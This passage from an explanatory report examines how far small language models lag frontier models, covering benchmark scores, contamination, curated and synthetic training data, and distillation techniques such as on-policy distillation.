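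Epoch AI thought the finding mattered for policy as well as for users, arguing in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that whatever frontier models can do will probably be widely available, and outside anyone's control, in less than a year. It warned in the original study that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

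The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, allows a rough update for 2026. In February 2026 Alibaba began offering Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. Epoch AI scores it at 144.9. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, at about 147, according to Epoch AI's list of frontier scores, so the small model was a little over ten months behind. The true lag could be anywhere from about five to fourteen months, because the confidence interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash runs from 141 to 151 and the frontier has been moving up by about 14 points a year. Qwen 3.5 Flash was also about 12 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out the same month, a gap of almost a year at the frontier's usual pace.

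### The position in December 2026

The newest small models have been scored on a much harder set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the firm's index, which averages nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Fewer than half are question-and-answer exams. In the knowledge-work test with the largest weight, a model gets a simulated business project with thousands of files and has to produce the spreadsheets and memos a professional would. In the main coding test, it has to change a real open-source program well enough that the maintainers would accept the change.

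On this version, Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B a score of 11, the highest of any open-weight model with fewer than 4 billion active parameters. Muse Glimmer 30B, a dense model from Meta, scored 6 with about eleven times as many active parameters as MiniCPM5. K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B, a mixture of experts with 36 billion total parameters, scored 14. MiniCPM5 wrote about 84,000 tokens per task, compared with 96,000 for K2 Horizon.

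These scores can't be compared directly with the 46 that Qwen3.6 27B got on Artificial Analysis' index in April 2026, because the firm replaces tests as models master them. The nearest comparisons are with Mistral Large 4 and the two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps a public catalogue of models, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0, which has the same nine tests as version 5.0.1. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 on version 4.3, which had a different mix of tests. A later Artificial Analysis listing has Fable 5.1 at 50 at a slightly lower effort setting, but doesn't give the index version. The best available estimate is therefore around 50 for the leading models, against 11 to 14 for the best small ones. The exact gap on version 5.0.1 may be several points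 larger or smaller, but that is a small change to a gap of nearly 40 points.

### Open-weight models are mostly not small

Readers can easily mistake reports that open models are "three months behind" for news about small models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, produced one such figure on 3 December 2026. He used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate scale that stays the same over time. For each major open-weight release, he looked back from the day the weights became public to the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal or higher score.

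By this method, the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, when the lag reached 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases were mostly two to six months behind, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek's R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the real lags are longer.

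These models are much larger than the ones in the previous subsection. Ergo has about a trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which Artificial Analysis ranked among the leading open-weight models in September, has 2.4 trillion, sixty times the 40-billion limit for a small model, and uses 95 billion of them for each token. Even at four bits per parameter, it needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory, far more than any gaming card has, so very few people can run it at home, though anyone may download it.

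Progress by open-weight models in general can't be used to measure progress by small ones, which lag further behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed by about four months since January 2026, while the small Qwen model of February trailed by about ten. The densing law suggests an even longer wait for a small model to catch a very large one. Going from 2.4 trillion parameters to 40 billion takes almost six halvings, or about 21 months at 3.5 months each. That estimate extends the law far beyond its data, which covers base models, most of them much smaller.

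### Can the scores be trusted?

Benchmark contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so the model can answer correctly from memory. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, demonstrated the problem by writing GSM1k, a new set of grade-school maths problems in the style of the popular public test GSM8K. Several families of open models did clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

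A developer can also train a model on thousands of exercises that resemble a public test without using any of its questions, which is harder to detect than training on the questions themselves. The model gets better at such exercises, but its score overstates what it can do elsewhere. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that developers can easily raise their scores on public tests by building practice environments that mimic the tasks.

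Tests with secret questions offer a partial check. A 2026 comparison of open and closed models used eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Both gaps were narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

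The difference seems to reflect how much developers have tuned their models to public tests, but there are other possible explanations. To keep their questions secret, the people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. Some of the private tests were also less private for the closed labs. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, and the ARC puzzle questions passed through closed companies' servers whenever testers ran their models. Either problem would make the open models look further behind than they are. Still, the two sets of benchmarks show much the same trend over time, although they have no questions in common. Public tests probably understate the gap but get the direction of change right.

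The comparison covers open models of every size, and nobody has made a similar one for small models alone. Epoch AI suspects that small models are tuned to public tests more heavily than large ones. If they are tuned at least as heavily, the lag of about ten months could easily be more than a year on unfamiliar work. Price comparisons at a fixed test score have the same weakness.

Contamination is less of a problem for the current Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks four of the index's nine tests as using private questions, and by the published weights those four tests make up half of the index. Contamination therefore can't explain much of the small models' scores there, which are low.

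Benchmarks may also miss what makes a model useful. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that closed models tend to be more robust in use than open models with similar scores, and that benchmarks don't measure the qualities that explain the difference. He also thinks that Chinese labs, which make most of the leading open-weight models, focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American labs do. In his account, they need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to raise money and attract users.

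Cloutier and colleagues partly disagree. They scored open and closed models on tests suited to three successive periods, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. The time open models took to catch up roughly halved from each period to the next. In the reasoning period, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the agentic period, when models began to do long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. For that period they chose recent tests to reduce the chance that models had memorised them.

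This result and the finding that the gap has widened since early 2025 could both be right, because the two studies measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to pass the closed model that began each period. The other study averages over many thresholds on many tests, including older ones. Open models could catch up quickly with each new kind of ability and still be slow to reach high scores on the hardest private tests.

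Even so, Cloutier and colleagues end up close to Lambert on daily use. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for real tasks. Only the second reason is about the model itself. All of this concerns open models in general, most of them large, so we can infer little from it about how a 30-billion-parameter model would feel to use. It is still a reason to treat a tie on a benchmark as weak evidence of a tie in practice.

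### Which kind of match the scores support

There is good evidence that small models can match large models from an earlier year, which is the easiest kind of match. In mid-2025 the best small models scored within a few points of o1, the strongest model in the world about seven months earlier. In early 2026 the lag was probably around ten months. The evidence is firm for exam-style questions but weaker for long pieces of work. A buyer who needs the ability of a 2025 frontier model can reasonably consider a small model if their tasks resemble those in the tests.

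A small model can match today's frontier models on one narrow task even if its average over many tests is lower. Limite's 94% on AIME is the clearest case, though a single-contest score is also the kind that tuning to the test is most likely to raise. Lambert expects businesses to increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. A narrow match suits that work well, since a company can check a small model on its own tasks before relying on it.

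The scores are evidence against the strongest claim, that a small model matches the best current models on any task. The best small models score about a quarter as high on Artificial Analysis' current index as the leading models did on the previous version, and contamination would make the true gap larger. Better data, larger teacher models and longer reasoning have all helped small models improve, but each has limits.

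## Can better data replace more data?

In June 2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues) introduced phi-1, a small Microsoft Research model that writes short Python programs and seemed to break the scaling laws. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens, when most rival models had trained on hundreds of billions. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and 47% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

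The team wanted training text that resembled a good textbook. Much public code teaches little because it consists of settings and fragments that make no sense without other files. So they kept about 6 billion tokens of code and programming discussion that a classifier had rated as educational, and added just under a billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5. After four days of training on eight chips, the model solved 29% of HumanEval. After seven more hours of training on 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, it solved 51%.

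The 7 billion figure counts each token once, but phi-1 went through its text about eight times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separates the two quantities:

D = U × Nₑ

U is the number of different tokens in the training data, Nₑ is the number of passes over them, and D is the total number of tokens processed. For phi-1, U was 7 billion and D was a little over 50 billion. Training compute depends on D, and by the usual formula phi-1's was about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 0.5% of StarCoder's.

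Phi-1 wrote only Python, had learned little about less common software packages, and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes. As Microsoft made its small models more general, it trained them on far more text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes phi-1.5, which added roughly 20 billion tokens of synthetic text (text written by a model) to phi-1's training data and did about as well as 7-billion-parameter models on nearly all of the team's tests. Phi-3 medium was trained on about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 340 per parameter.

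Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives its pretraining total as about 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 700 per parameter. Pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, more than for Llama 3 8B and about 2,100 times as many as for phi-1. Without repeats, the text came to about 3.3 trillion tokens. Synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up only 580 billion of those, but they were repeated so often that they supplied 55% of the training.

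Phi-4 beat its teacher model, OpenAI's larger GPT-4o, by 56% to 51% on GPQA's science questions and by 80% to 75% on the MATH competition problems. It trailed on MMLU, 85% to 88%. Microsoft had used its better data to build a stronger model and was no longer trying to train on little data.

### Filtering the web

The simplest way to improve web text is to discard most of it. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured how much each cleaning step helps. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then trained models of the same size with the same recipe on different selections of that text, so any difference in scores had to come from the text. Their main score averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

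Extracting the text from the web pages without menus and other clutter raised the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to 24.1. The next step was deduplication, in which a program keeps a compact record of the passages it has already processed and drops any repeats. This leaves more varied data and makes the model less likely to memorise passages.

A classifier, a small program that sorts documents into good and bad, then scored the remaining documents. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. Instructions with model answers, combined with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, worked much better as examples of good text than Wikipedia articles did. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with these examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia. Keeping only the top 10% of documents gave a score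 of 41.0, compared with 38.7 for the top 20%. The classifier, which uses only words and pairs of words, also worked better than asking a language model to judge each document.

The table lists MMLU scores for models of about the same size. The first two rows are the controlled comparison because only the training data differs.

| Training data | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
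| FineWeb-Edu, another filtered web collection | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 37% |
| DataComp-LM's filtered text | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 51% |
| Llama 2's private data | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 46% |
| DataComp-LM's filtered text plus code and maths | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 64% |
| Llama 3's private data | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66% |

Li and colleagues' model used a seventh of the compute Llama 2 did, yet beat it by five points on MMLU and tied with it on the 22-test average. When the same team trained for longer, on about nine times as many tokens, the MMLU score rose another 13 points. Better text improves a model more per token, but a developer who has it still gains from using more of it.

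Filtering also needs a great deal of text to start with, even though it leaves less to train on. The team had to collect and sort 240 trillion tokens to get 3.8 trillion, about 1.6%. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC*, a data project at Nvidia, that filters this strict remove about 90% of the documents and leave too little for a 15-trillion-token run.

Lourie and colleagues doubted that small experiments can predict how changing the data affects results at large scale. Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging, at least over a modest range of model sizes. They ranked ten ways of selecting data, and the rankings were much the same with 2.8-billion-parameter models as with 7-billion-parameter ones (a correlation of 0.98), and fairly similar even with 400-million-parameter models (0.84).

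### Rewriting it

If there isn't enough good text, a developer can have a language model turn ordinary web pages into better training text, such as questions and answers or a tutorial. This may help partly because web text bears little resemblance to the conversations people have with these models, with dialogue making up under 3% of it. Another possible reason, given by Abdin and colleagues, is that a person writing up a maths solution may put the final answer first, having worked it out elsewhere, so a model that learns from the text has to predict the answer before any of the steps. When a model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it.

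DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes one of the largest reported reductions in training data. The company trained 8-billion-parameter models of the same design, each on 180 billion tokens from a different dataset. The model trained on a mixture of 40% rewritten text and 60% ordinary web text needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the one trained on 180 billion tokens of web text alone, a 7.7-fold reduction. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture also beat an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the web text, averaging 60.8% over 14 tests compared with 56.6%.

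DatologyAI sells data curation, and it chose a lightly cleaned web collection as its baseline. It also rewrote pages it had already filtered, so the 7.7-fold saving reflects both filtering and rewriting. The saving was 2.7-fold against Nvidia's synthetic text, the best competing dataset.

How the model rewrites text matters a lot. In a smaller test, DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. A model trained on 10 billion tokens twice scored 45.5%, and one trained on 20 billion different tokens scored 46.2%. Having another model continue the existing documents also gave 46.2%, but the company's full recipe gave 50.4%. Plain paraphrasing may add little that repetition does not, which could explain why Qin and colleagues found that paraphrased text beat repeated text only for very small models or very small collections.

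Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, 2026) found the same pattern when they compared a dozen kinds of rewriting. Turning web pages into maths problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials produced better training data than the best web text. Condensing the pages or rewriting them in the style of Wikipedia improved on the originals but fell short of the best web text.

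They also found that variety matters more than neatness. Qwen 3, one of the writer models they tried, followed the maths format perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 texts with the same word. SmolLM2 finished only 68% of its solutions, but its text was much more varied, and models learned more from it.

Researchers outside the data business have confirmed part of the saving. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text needed a fifth to a tenth of the training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did clearly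 worse. The benefit of rewriting seemed smaller for larger models, so these savings may not carry over in full to a frontier model.

### Writing exercises

Exercises written from scratch seem to help most with reasoning and programming. Phi-1.5's developers trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on different data. The model trained only on filtered web text solved 17% of the programming problems in HumanEval, the one trained on synthetic text and filtered code solved 34%, and the one trained on all three kinds of data solved 41%.

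Making generated exercises varied and correct takes work. GPT-3.5 repeats the same few exercises when simply asked for thousands, so phi-1's developers varied the topics, the intended readers and the names of the functions to write. For Phi-4, Microsoft had a model answer each collected question several times, then dropped questions where all the answers agreed, because they were too easy, and those where none did, because they were too hard or unclear. Microsoft also ran generated code against tests.

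A model trained only on synthetic text answers fewer factual questions correctly. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model this way. It beat Phi-3 medium on most tests, including by 12 points on HumanEval, but scored 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, so they kept web text in the training data for Phi-4.

### Training on a fixed amount of text

Some researchers fix the amount of training text and look for the best model it can produce. The best-known effort is the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain its premise in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which is that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter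 track. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the fourth round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

Warstadt and colleagues report that, on BabyLM's own tests, the first BabyLM winners outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly measure grammar, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A model can learn which sentences are grammatical from far less text than it needs to learn chemistry or contract law.

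A second line of work assumes unlimited compute. Computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text, so it may be worth using more of it on each token. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the text at 200 million tokens and trained larger models on it many times, with strong regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a model from memorising. They also combined the predictions of several models. They estimate that this recipe could reach the same loss as a standard one while using 5.17 times less data. They could then train a single model, eight times smaller than the group, to imitate it and keep 83% of the gain from combining models.

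NanoGPT Slowrun is an open contest in which entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they like, and the lowest loss on unfamiliar text wins. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that by March a group of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in all, matched what a standard model would get from a billion tokens, or ten times as much data. The group used 180 parameters for every training token, while the Chinchilla rule recommends one parameter for every 20 tokens.

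An older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, instead fixes the target loss and the hardware, and the fastest training run wins. Its results have also been useful for much larger models. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that came out of the speedrun.

These data-limited models are all far from general ability. Matching a model trained on a billion tokens is a good result for one trained on 100 million, but Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 26% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. A model trained on 100 million tokens would almost certainly do no better than guessing. The contests are useful for finding methods, but their winners are unlikely to work as assistants.

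### Post-training on a thousand examples

The most extreme "less data" claims concern only post-training. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with written-out reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition maths. It scored 57% on AIME 2024, though seven of those percentage points came from making it generate longer reasoning at test time. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) also used about a thousand examples.

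A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would total 10 million tokens, a millionth of what Phi-4 processed in pretraining. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already trained on trillions of tokens, including a great deal of mathematics, and Alibaba had post-trained it to follow instructions. The examples mainly taught it to work through problems at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the ability to reason as "latent in pretrained weights".

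Phi-1 offers some support for this explanation. Its exercises used only basic Python, yet training on them also made it better at using Pygame and Tkinter, software libraries that the exercises did not cover. It had presumably learned about the libraries in pretraining but could not use them well before the exercises.

If the explanation is right, a model pretrained on less data should need many more examples in post-training. Limite, with only 237 billion tokens of pretraining, started its post-training with 5.5 million worked solutions. The comparison with Qwen2.5-32B isn't controlled, because Limite is also much smaller and its developers were aiming for a much higher score. Ordinary post-training also uses a lot of data. Phi-4's used around 8 billion tokens of example answers, more than all the distinct text in phi-1's training.

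Very large models wrote the reasoning in the thousand examples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini wrote it for the original s1 set and DeepSeek's R1 wrote it for a later version.

### Does curated data teach the test?

Training a model on exercises that resemble a public test can inflate its score on that test. The exercises used to train phi-1 look a lot like HumanEval, since both ask a model to complete a short Python function.

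Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this by searching for exercises that shared long runs of words with HumanEval problems. They found only four matches, all false alarms. They then removed every exercise that was even loosely similar to a test problem, up to 354,000 of the 880,000, and retrained the model. The retrained phi-1 still scored 45%, ahead of the 41.5% StarCoder got with a helpful prompt.

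Phi-1's developers split HumanEval into the 71 problems that closely resembled one of the original exercises and the 93 that did not. The original phi-1 solved 82% of the similar problems, against 58% for StarCoder with the prompt. On the rest it solved 27%, against 29%. A separate team also wrote 50 unusual problems and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Phi-1 got 52% and StarCoder 51%. So phi-1's lead on HumanEval came from practice on similar problems. On unfamiliar problems it roughly tied with StarCoder, which is still remarkable for a model a twelfth of the size trained on less than a hundredth of the text.

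Later work has stronger evidence against outright contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. Li and colleagues deleted passages that matched MMLU questions from their training text and retrained the model, and its score went from 51.8% to 52.7%. Microsoft tested Phi-4 on the American AMC maths contests of November 2024, held after the model's training data had been collected, and it beat much larger models there too.

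It is harder to rule out that rewritten text raises scores by resembling the tests' format. Niklaus and colleagues found fewer traces of test questions in their rewritten text than in the original web pages, but the gains were uneven. Rewriting text as tables with questions raised the score on SQuAD, which tests reading with questions about a passage, by almost 19 points, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. They warn that some of the improvement reflects text that looks like the benchmarks. Kang and colleagues' result is harder to explain that way because they measured loss on ordinary text, such as books and articles, where an exam format couldn't help. I expect rewriting makes training more efficient, but by less than the test scores suggest.

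### Who pays for the model that wrote the data?

Phi-1 was trained on only 7 billion tokens, but some of them were written by GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on far more. If the cost of training GPT-3.5 is included, there may be no saving.

The usual reply is that the model that writes the training data already exists and can be small. Niklaus and colleagues found that a writer model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. DatologyAI saw little gain from writers larger than 3 billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter writer did better than a 3-billion one, but that increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement.

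Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to generate 486 billion tokens. At the speed of Li and colleagues' runs, training a 7-billion-parameter model once on that much text would take about 12,900 hours, so generating the text takes more chip time than a single short training run. A run the size of Phi-4's would take roughly 540,000 hours at the same speed, and generating the text would add less than 3% to that. An earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model to write the text spent about 352,000 hours on 400 billion tokens, so the choice of model can determine whether rewriting is worthwhile.

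Developers can also reuse the text. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) describes a post-training set of 30,000 examples that was expensive to produce, but each training run on it took 10 chip-hours, compared with 192 for a set of about 590,000 examples. The savings from training two models covered the extra cost.

These replies address cost better than they address how much data is needed. Small models that write synthetic text have usually trained on a lot of text themselves, and some of what they learned passes into what they write. DatologyAI concedes this about its continuation test, where the writing model had trained on far more than the 20 billion tokens in the experiment. A developer who starts from synthetic text can correctly report a small training set, but somebody first had to gather the large one used to train the writing model.

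## How do small models learn from larger ones?

In distillation, a small model, the student, trains on the output of a larger one, the teacher. Training phi-1 on exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote was a simple case. The original method conveys much more information, because the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers.

### The teacher's full set of probabilities

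In ordinary training, the student gets one correct answer for each example. A teacher gives a probability to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a good image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives a very small probability that it is a garbage truck, but a far smaller one that it is a carrot. A student can learn from that difference which things resemble each other.

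A network first computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summed over all the answers j

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so unlikely answers get larger shares.

Suppose a text begins "She poured the coffee into a" and only three words can follow. With invented scores for the teacher, the training targets are:

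| Next word | Teacher's score | Target from the text alone | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 8 | 100% | 88.1% | 72.1% |
| mug | 6 | 0% | 11.9% | 26.5% |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.3% |

At T = 1, training changes the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. If the student starts by giving each word a third, training on the text alone pushes "cup" up by 0.67 and pushes "mug" and "Tuesday" down by 0.33 each, as if they were equally bad. Training on the teacher's target pushes "Tuesday" down by 0.33 but "mug" by only 0.21. The teacher's target gives the student the figure of about 12% for "mug" in one copy of the sentence, whereas the student would need roughly a thousand copies to estimate it from text alone to within a percentage point.

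At T = 1, "Tuesday" and any other absurd word would both have probabilities so close to zero that the difference between them hardly affects training. Raising the temperature makes such differences count. Hinton and colleagues combined two goals in one loss:

loss = λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − λ) × H(correct answer, student at T = 1)

The cross-entropy H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is lowest when the student's probabilities q equal the target p. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts, and the best results came from giving the correct answer a fairly small weight. The adjustments from the teacher's part shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps a change in the temperature T from also changing the balance between the two parts.

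On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, softened with a temperature of 20. In another run, the smaller network trained on no images of 3s. After a correction to a single number, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

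Distillation needs less tuning for language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that the best students came from a temperature of T = 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. Training only on those probabilities, without the correct answers (λ = 1), did about as well as the best mixture of the two.

### Learning from written answers

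A developer has to be able to run the teacher to use its full probabilities. Customers of a closed model usually get only its text, but a student can train on that text like any other. Because the teacher's samples follow its probabilities, training on enough of them has the same aim as matching the probabilities, according to *On-Policy Distillation* by Thinking Machines, an AI company that runs a model-training service.

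The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had its large reasoning model write about 800,000 samples, then used them to train six open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It did not train these six with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and gets a reward for each right answer. For comparison, it trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with reinforcement learning and no teacher for more than 10,000 steps.

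| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 70% | 59% | 53% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 29% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47% | 55% | 40% |
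| OpenAI GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9% | 50% | 33% |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test, including by 26 points on AIME. Early in the project, DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, but neither improved meaningfully, and their answers got longer and more repetitive. A later attempt on a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics did better. It scored 22% on AIME 2024, compared with 8% for the ordinary version of that model and 56% for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

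The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but far lower on science and programming. Every Qwen student trailed R1 on all three tests, and the smaller ones trailed by more. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve small models, but that going beyond what existing models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

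Small models can learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long, elaborate reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a "small model learnability gap". Small models may also pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, a problem Thinking Machines mentions.

### Grading the student's own work

A student trained only on the teacher's answers gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. After an early error, it has to continue from a situation it did not see in training, and it makes more errors. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is more like playing many games and finding out only who won.

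On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades every move. Agarwal and colleagues introduced an early version in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The student then gets a reward for each token:

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

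If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is log(0.05 / 0.5), or about −2.3. If both give the token the same probability, the reward is zero.

In one example, the student was asked about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the phrases where the reasoning went wrong, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before it.

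On-policy distillation takes little computation because the student generates the answers and the teacher only scores them. In figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, republished by Thinking Machines, a student already trained on written answers scored 55% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 68% using 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74% using 1,800. In its own test, Thinking Machines raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that training on more of the teacher's written answers would have taken about two million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times if one counts the computation used to write those answers.

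Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as a search for good strategies. A small model that learns from an already trained larger model can skip that search, which is part of why it needs less training.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 into versions with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of maths problems. When the models reasoned at length, the teacher solved 86% of problems in a single attempt, on average across the three sets, while the students solved 65%, 39% and 29%, from largest to smallest. In all 27 comparisons, the distilled student solved a smaller share of problems in a single attempt than it had solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation. So the training mostly made students more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. There were exceptions, such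 as the 4-billion-parameter student on AIME 2026, where the share of problems it could solve in at least one attempt rose from 40% to 70%.

The smallest students also failed to learn when to stop writing. The teacher rarely signaled a stop where the student had not already stopped, so distillation only kept the student's good stops and removed its bad ones. Before training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was right only about 4% of the time when it stopped, so after training it almost never stopped. It often wrote the correct value and kept going until it ran out of space.

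Large developers now also use distillation to combine specialist models. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, reports that several of them train separate models in mathematics, programming and other fields, then use these as teachers for a single student. DeepSeek-V4 was built this way, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and better than it only in their own fields.

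### Choosing a teacher

If a good teacher helps, one might expect the best available teacher to produce the best student. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tested this for pretraining. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the results. In simplified form it is

Lₛ = Lₜ + m × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

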